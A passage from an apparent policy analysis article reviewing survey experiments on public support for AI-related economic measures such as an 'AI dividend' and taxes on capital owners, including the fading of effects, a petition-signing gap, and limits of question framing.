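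The effects did not last either. About two months later, the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again and found no differences in policy preferences between the groups. Major events had occurred in between, including Trump's election and the collapse of Germany's government, but the effects of a single statement would probably have faded anyway.

The study also tested whether participants would act on their opinions. Almost 43% said they would sign one of three petitions about AI, but when the researchers gave them a link to Change.org at the end of the survey, about 3% of the sample signed. Some people surely closed the page because they were tired or wanted to stay anonymous. Still, the gap is a reason to be cautious about the 69% support for Sanders's stock transfer, since most of those supporters were only "somewhat" in favor.

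*AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026), a trial registered in June, deals more directly with ownership. The two Cornell researchers planned to survey 1,500 people, who would watch a video about technology replacing workers, a video about technology making workers more productive, or an unrelated economics lesson. Separately, half would read that AI may increase the returns to owning assets such as stock, software and data centers, and that richer households own most of these assets. The researchers have not posted results.

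The ownership text is close to what a supporter of an AI dividend might say on television, but participants read it near the end, after the questions on general redistribution and AI regulation and just before those on wealth inequality and taxes on capital. The trial can therefore show whether the text increases support for taxing owners, but not whether it increases support for making everyone an owner.

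None of these studies changes only the name of an AI-funded payment. Verasight's experiment varied the senator but not the plan, and everyone who saw its list of seven ideas saw the term "AI dividend". The 39.9% who checked that box might have been just as likely to choose an "AI tax rebate", or they might not have chosen the same payment if Verasight had called it "AI welfare".
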